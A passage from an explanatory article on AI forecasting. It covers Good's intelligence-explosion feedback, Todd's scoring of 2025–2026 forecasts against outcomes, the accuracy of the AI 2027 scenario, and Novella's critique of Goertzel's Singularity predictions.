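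Still, this is the kind of feedback that Good described, and it began well before any machine was better than people at everything. It doesn't yet show an explosion, because a company whose researchers became twice as productive once and never improved further would show the same jump in its first year. Estimates of the returns to research are consistent with either a one-time jump or an explosion. Evidence for an explosion would be a pace of progress that keeps rising as each generation of models takes over more of the work.

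### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

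| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

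The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. More than a thousand AI researchers answered the survey in December 2024. Less than two years later, their median forecast had proved wrong by about 28 years.

Todd's explanation for his own errors supports extrapolating from the curves. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last or progress would return to its earlier pace, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. He would have been more accurate if he had extended the faster trend.

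His worst forecast came from an argument about causes. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. That was a sensible belief in 2025, and many mathematicians would have shared it. Yudkowsky prefers to forecast by thinking through causes, and this method goes wrong whenever such a belief turns out to be false.

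One of the most accurate forecasts combined the two approaches. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, extends trends in computing power and ability until AI takes over AI research, and the resulting feedback then speeds up progress. Events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, though it underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. The scenario's most dramatic events occur in 2027 and later, so its account of an intelligence explosion remains untested.

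Todd's comparison covers only eighteen months, and AI progress sped up during that time. Forecasters who always expect rapid progress would have looked accurate whatever their reasons. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to forecast AI a year or two ahead than about whether a Singularity will come.

Goertzel's idea of a Transcension doesn't require any particular rate of progress, but he now gives dates too. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a blog post by the neurologist Steven Novella, describes a talk in which Goertzel predicted a superintelligent AGI between 2027 and 2032. His three reasons were the recent exponential progress of narrow AI, Kurzweil's general rule of exponential progress, and his own software, OpenCog Hyperon, which is meant to combine many specialized programs into one mind.

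Novella did not find the extrapolation convincing. He pointed out that airliners have not become faster in 50 years, and that enthusiasts had wrongly expected hydrogen to replace other fuels. He thought Hyperon was the best of the three reasons because it at least concerned a specific way of building AGI, though he expected AGI to take 20 to 30 years. He also argued that the extrapolations would be almost worthless if AGI needed a quantum computer with a million qubits (quantum bits), as Goertzel admitted it might.

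The reason Novella liked least has proved the most accurate so far. Goertzel did not think large language models were themselves on a path to AGI, but nearly all the progress since his talk has come from those models and the agents companies built on them, and very little from systems like Hyperon.
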